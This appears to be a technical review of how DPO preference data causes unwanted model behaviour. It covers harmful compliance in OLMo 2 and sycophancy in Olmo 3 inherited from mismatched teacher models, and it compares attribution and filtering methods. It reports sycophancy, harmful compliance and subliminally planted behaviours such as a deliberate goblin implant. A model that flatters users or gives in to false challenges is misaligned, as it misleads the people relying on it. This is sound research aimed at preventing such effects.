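1. Collect prompts that the model answers differently before and after DPO. Run both answers through the SFT checkpoint and average the activations over the tokens of each. The behaviour-change vector is b = the average over prompts of [a(x, answer after DPO) − a(x, answer before DPO)].
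2. For each preference pair, use the same checkpoint and layer to compute d = a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻), where y⁺ is the chosen reply and y⁻ the rejected one.
3. Rank the pairs by the cosine similarity of b and d.

A pair ranks high if going from its rejected reply to its chosen one changes the activations in the same direction as DPO changed the model's answers. The score resembles Projection Difference but uses the rejected reply in place of the model's own answer. Because cosine similarity ignores the size of the activation change, a pair of nearly identical replies can rank as high as a pair of very different ones.

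Xiao and Aranguri tested the method on OLMo 2 7B. During DPO, the model began to comply with some harmful requests if the prompt also contained a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. They computed b from 150 such prompts. Adding b to the SFT checkpoint's activations made it comply too, but only when the formatting instruction was present, so the vector seems to have captured this particular behavior.

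Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked of the 378,000 pairs and repeating DPO reduced harmful replies to 120 other prompts by 63%. Reversing the labels of those pairs instead reduced harmful replies by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics performance.

For comparison, Xiao and Aranguri adapted LESS, which compares compressed gradients without a Hessian, and had GPT-5-mini rate how toxic each reply was. Both alternatives did better than the probe when the fewest pairs were removed, but the probe did best when 30,000 were removed. Ranking the data took 12 H100-hours with the probe and 128 with LESS, and the GPT-5-mini ratings cost $500.

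A person could have recognised the cause in this case, because in the five highest-ranked pairs the chosen reply complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected reply refused. The success therefore doesn't show that the method can find pairs that look harmless.

### Training on replies from different teachers

Blank and colleagues studied preference pairs that look harmless. Their main test used 1,000 questions and 11 challenges that don't suggest another answer. On this test, Olmo 3 7B's rate of giving in rose from 12.5% to 31.6% during DPO.

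About half of the DPO data is based on an idea that *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes, that a model can learn from the difference between two replies even if the better one is weak. Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen replies in this half, and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. For most of the other pairs, GPT-4.1 selected the chosen and rejected replies from those written by a pool of 23 models. When Blank and colleagues trained on each part separately, the rate rose to 38.1% with the Qwen pairs and 21.1% with the GPT-judged pairs.

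The two Qwen models, the "teachers", also differ in sycophancy. On the same test, Qwen3-32B gave in 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 0.6%. To test whether the student was learning this difference, Blank and colleagues kept the prompts, generated new replies with nine models from three families, and trained 15 new versions of Olmo 3 7B. The table shows some of the results, along with those for the original pair, as percentages.

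| Teacher for chosen replies | Its rate | Teacher for rejected replies | Its rate | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 13.6 | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 | Qwen3-32B | 13.6 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.3 | Qwen3-4B | 6.7 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.7 | Qwen3-14B | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.4 | OLMo 2 32B | 27.1 | 17.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 27.1 | OLMo 2 7B | 46.4 | 11.9 |

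The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates predicted the student's rate well, accounting for 76% of the variation (R² = 0.76). Blank and colleagues give the rate with the original labels as 35% in their discussion and 38.1% in their full results. Reversing the labels lowered the rate to 0.6%, far below the rate before DPO.

With the labels reversed, the model still gave in 81.7% of the time when the user named a wrong option. Its accuracy on a standard knowledge test also fell from 56.3% to 39.3%, partly because it had become wordy and ran out of space before giving an answer. R² falls to about 0.61 when recalculated from the published rates without the three students that learned from Qwen3-0.6B's replies as the chosen ones.

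The teachers' size could also explain part of the correlation, because larger models were often more sycophantic. The OLMo 2 models separate the two explanations because the smaller one gives in more often. The student became more sycophantic when the smaller model wrote the chosen replies, as Blank and colleagues' explanation predicts. But Qwen3-14B gives in slightly less often than Qwen3-4B, and choosing its replies still nearly doubled the student's rate. Some other difference between large and small models probably contributes too.

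The effect also occurs in Tülu 3 8B and with other training objectives. Tülu's own preference data, which GPT judged, had lowered its rate from 11.4% to 7.0%, but training on the same prompts raised it to 27.0% after Blank and colleagues replaced the replies with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. Six objectives other than DPO that contrast good and bad replies raised Olmo 3's rate to at least 32%.

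### How a difference between teachers reaches the student

Suppose that teacher C writes every chosen reply and teacher R every rejected one. Given two replies to the same prompt, y and y′, the probability that y is the one from C is

p_C(y) p_R(y′) / [p_C(y) p_R(y′) + p_C(y′) p_R(y)] = σ(ln[p_C(y)/p_R(y)] − ln[p_C(y′)/p_R(y′)]).

This has the same form as the reward model's formula for the probability of a preference. The reward that best explains the labels is therefore r(y) = ln[p_C(y)/p_R(y)]. DPO's own, implicit reward is β ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)], where π is the student's probability and π_ref its probability before DPO. Setting the two rewards equal gives

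π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · [p_C(y)/p_R(y)]^(1/β).

A kind of reply therefore becomes more likely if C produces it more often than R does, even if both rarely do. Qwen3-32B usually stands by its answer, but it gives in more than 22 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Ordinary SFT on the chosen replies lacks this contrast, which may be why it raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did.

The derivation leaves a gap, because it applies to the prompts in the training data and those prompts contain almost no challenges to an answer. The student must somehow carry the teachers' difference over to "Are you sure?" The first step of training suggests how. Before that step, π equals π_ref, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has the same weight. The update then follows the average over all pairs of

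∇log π(y⁺) − ∇log π(y⁻).

Differences common to all the pairs accumulate in this average, while those specific to one pair mostly cancel out. If some of the parameters that distinguish Qwen3-32B's style from Qwen3-0.6B's also affect how readily the student gives in to a challenge, training on recipes or code could change its response. Reversing every label would reverse this first update.

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, propose a more general theory, in which the log-probability of reply y to prompt x under a system prompt s is approximately the dot product of two vectors, φ(s) · ψ(x, y). The vector φ(s) depends only on the system prompt, and ψ(x, y) only on the prompt and reply. Shetty, Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes with the same title, add the working assumption that fine-tuning mostly moves the model's default vector, φ with no system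 prompt, toward the sum of the training examples' ψ vectors. If the vectors of many unrelated examples each point slightly toward the vector for "always agree with the user", the trained model could behave as if it had received that instruction.

### Looking for the responsible pairs

Blank and colleagues first looked for overt examples of sycophancy among Olmo 3's 260,000 preference pairs. Only 4% contained more than one exchange with the user. A keyword search followed by an automated check found 11 pairs in which the user corrected a fact, and none showed sycophantic agreement.

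Claude Sonnet 5 also judged whether each reply endorsed the user's position, and found that 5.9% of chosen replies and 6.4% of rejected ones did. When exactly one of the two replies endorsed a false belief, that reply was chosen only 10.6% of the time. If DPO had simply taught the model to prefer the kind of reply chosen in such pairs, it would have made the model less sycophantic.

They then tried probe-based attribution, with b computed from answers to the test questions. Removing up to 60,000 of the highest-ranked pairs did not reduce sycophancy.

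Logit-linear selection, the method that Aden-Ali and colleagues derived from their theory, takes a different approach. It scores each pair by how much a system prompt s shifts the model's preference toward the chosen reply:

[log p(y⁺ | x, s) − log p(y⁻ | x, s)] − [log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)].

If the system prompt raises the log-probability of the chosen reply by 3 and that of the rejected reply by 1, the pair scores 2. Aden-Ali and colleagues used this method to select pairs that contained no Spanish but taught a model to reply in Spanish.

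Blank and colleagues tried 12 system prompts and chose one that told the model to yield to social pressure. In a preliminary test, this prompt raised the rate at which the model gave in from 22.6% to 38.6%. A prompt that called the model "extremely sycophantic" raised it by only 0.8 points, so the wording of the target matters.

They then trained on the 25,000 highest-scoring Qwen pairs. With Olmo 3's own training settings, the resulting model was no more sycophantic than one trained on 25,000 random pairs. With 12 other settings, the increase over random selection was less than 3 points. Removing the 25,000 pairs from the data did not reduce sycophancy either. The same method did increase sycophancy when applied to Tülu 2.5, a preference dataset drawn from more varied sources.

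Finally, they trained on random subsets of the Qwen pairs.

| Qwen pairs used for DPO | Rate of giving in |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |
| 125,000 | 38.1% |

Matching the official DPO model's 31.6% took about 75,000 pairs. Blank and colleagues infer that a developer could delete more than 70% of the full dataset without affecting sycophancy. That follows only if the remaining pairs are all Qwen pairs, because a random 30% of the dataset would contain fewer than 40,000 Qwen pairs.

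### Whether failed filtering shows a diffuse signal

Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is diffuse. To see when that conclusion follows, suppose each pair makes a separate contribution to sycophancy and the contributions add up. Let μ be the average contribution, τ the standard deviation between pairs, and ρ the correlation between a method's scores and the true contributions. If scores and contributions both follow a bell curve, removing the top-ranked 20% of pairs removes this share of the total:

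0.2 × (1 + 1.4 ρτ/μ).

Random removal takes away 20%. The table shows what a perfect ranking and a poor one would remove.

| Variation between pairs (τ/μ) | Perfect ranking (ρ = 1) | Poor ranking (ρ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 21% |
| 1 | 48% | 23% |
| 10 | 300% | 48% |

A figure above 100% means that the remaining pairs would reduce sycophancy. If all the pairs contribute almost equally, even a perfect ranking does little better than chance. A poor ranking also does little better than chance, even when the pairs differ as much as in the second row. So if one method fails, we can't tell from that alone whether the signal is diffuse or the ranking is bad.

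The probe's ranking may be unreliable. Xiao and Aranguri ran both answers through the SFT checkpoint, but Blank and colleagues' formula takes the activations for the later answer from the DPO checkpoint. Blank and colleagues' vector could therefore include changes in the model's activations that are unrelated to sycophancy. The answers in the test were also very short, often a single letter, whereas the replies in the preference data can be long. However, Blank and colleagues chose the layer where the vector had the strongest causal effect on sycophancy, so it probably captured at least part of the behaviour.

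Sycophancy also depends weakly on the amount of data. Cutting the Qwen pairs by 40%, from 125,000 to 75,000, lowered the rate by only 7 points. If a filter removed slightly more of the signal than random deletion, its advantage would be hard to detect.

The failure of logit-linear selection is stronger evidence for a diffuse signal, because the method doesn't depend on the probe's vector and it worked on Tülu 2.5. Selection from Tülu 2.5 was stricter, taking the top 10% rather than at least the top 20%. But if the scores are normally distributed, that raises the average selected score only from 1.4 to 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, which probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

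The results from the random subsets are also consistent with a small share of the pairs causing the behaviour. If only 5% of the pairs caused it, a random 10,000 would contain about 500 of them and a random 50,000 about 2,500, so sycophancy would still rise smoothly with the size of the subset. Changing the teachers shows that the cause lies in the replies rather than the prompts, but it doesn't show that every reply contributes. A diffuse signal is still the most plausible explanation, since two different methods failed and the mechanism predicts it. A more direct test would be to divide the Qwen pairs by subject into groups of equal size and train on each group alone. If the signal is diffuse, every group should raise sycophancy by a similar amount.

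Influence functions might produce a better ranking than the probe because they estimate how training on a pair affects the model's response to a challenge, but they can't make the pairs differ more than they do. The existing evidence is also discouraging. LESS performed worse than the probe on OLMo 2, and Rosser and Lee found that EK-FAC was mostly no better than random removal on SFT data. No one appears to have tried EK-FAC on Olmo 3's preference pairs.

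Adding up influence scores may be more useful here than ranking them, because a ranking depends only on the differences between pairs, while a sum also includes what they have in common. A researcher could sum the scores for each teacher combination before training the students, then check whether the sums predict how sycophantic the students become.

### Attribution to groups of pairs

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a way to attribute behaviour to groups of examples before training. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give the details. They used sparse autoencoders, as Kowal and colleagues did for fine-tuning data, to split a model's activations into features. They combined related features into concepts and sorted the preference pairs into groups with similar content. For each group and concept, they computed

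Δ = (average of u inside the group) − (average of u outside it),

where u measures how much more a concept appears in the chosen reply than in the rejected one. A large positive Δ suggests that DPO will strengthen the concept in that context.

To test the predictions, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on Olmo 3's data and compared its replies before and after DPO. For concepts across the whole dataset, predicted and actual changes agreed closely (R² = 0.9). Predictions for particular kinds of prompt were less accurate (R² = 0.58), perhaps because each kind often made up only about 0.1% of the data. These figures cover every concept the method identified, so they don't measure how well it predicts sycophancy specifically.

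The method found one narrow form of sycophancy. After DPO, the model praised users' grand but nonsensical ideas about physics, to which it had previously responded neutrally. Goodfire's tests showed little change in sycophancy generally, although it had expected DPO to increase it. Bhalla and colleagues found few other preference pairs with clearly sycophantic replies, even with a sycophancy probe. Their attempts to prevent the physics behaviour during training did not reduce it by a statistically significant amount.

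The method worked better when the cause was easier to see. By the Allen Institute's own account (Ai2, 2026), Goodfire traced part of a loss of safety to pairs in which the chosen reply encouraged compliance with a harmful request. Bhalla and colleagues also deliberately trained a model to mention goblins by altering the replies to 5% of the SFT and DPO prompts. The model then mentioned goblins in about half of its replies on one set of tests, and several changes to training largely prevented this.

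The subtraction in Δ is a serious limitation for Blank and colleagues' problem. If chosen replies are more deferential than rejected ones by the same small amount in every group, the average inside each group equals the average outside it, and Δ is zero for every group. Bhalla and colleagues subtract the outside average because chosen replies may activate more features simply by being longer, but this would also remove a signal that all the Qwen pairs share. Grouping examples by subject therefore helps with behaviour that depends on the subject, but not with a difference between two teachers that appears in every group.

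Grouping pairs by the model that wrote the replies is better suited to a signal spread across many pairs. Xiao and Aranguri removed every pair that contained a reply from any of four suspect models, out of 20 in the data, and reduced OLMo 2's harmful compliance by 84%. If all 20 models had appeared equally often, this would have removed about 37% of the pairs, so the result isn't directly comparable with the 63% reduction from removing 8% of pairs. Different ranking methods also produced different sets of four models. With so few groups, however, a developer can test the candidates by retraining, which is impossible for 260,000 separate pairs.

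Another option is to summarize the whole dataset in words. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for the system prompt that best explains the preference labels. They first optimize a string of artificial tokens to lower the DPO loss, then ask the model to put those tokens into words. They keep the wordings that lower the loss most.

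Hu and colleagues tried this method on 25,000 pairs that logit-linear selection had chosen from Tülu 2.5 to promote sycophancy. One prompt recovered with Olmo 3 7B included "I will only compliment you", but also a strange remark about carbohydrates. Some of the prompts recovered with Llama and Qwen models revealed almost nothing about sycophancy. As a control, they ran the method on random pairs from Tülu 2.5, and it almost always produced generic prompts. They have not yet tried it on data with an unplanned effect, like the pairs Blank and colleagues studied. With such data, one prompt might capture only the most obvious difference between the replies.

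### Choosing the teacher models

Developers can act on these results without locating the responsible pairs. Before generating any data, they can measure how often each candidate teacher gives in to users, which only requires running the models on a set of questions. Blank and colleagues recommend choosing teachers with similar levels of sycophancy, for example by having a judge select replies from a large pool of models. A pool doesn't guarantee balance, since the GPT-judged half of Olmo 3's data still raised the rate from 12.5% to 21.1%. The stronger models in a pool tend to win the comparisons, and they may also be more sycophantic.

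Preference training can avoid the increase without reducing general knowledge. When OLMo 2 32B's replies were chosen over OLMo 2 7B's, the student gave in 11.9% of the time and scored 57.6% on the knowledge test, close to the 57.7% scored with the original Qwen pair. Developers would still have to check whether using such a pair loses other benefits of preference training, because Blank and colleagues did not compare the students' general helpfulness.

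Teachers also have to be tested on each kind of sycophancy separately. When the user named a wrong option, the student trained on OLMo 2 32B's replies still agreed 96.8% of the time, nearly the same rate as before DPO. Blank and colleagues did not measure flattery or social sycophancy, so two teachers that look balanced on their test could still differ in how much they praise users and pass that difference on to the student. They also trained only students with 7 or 8 billion parameters.
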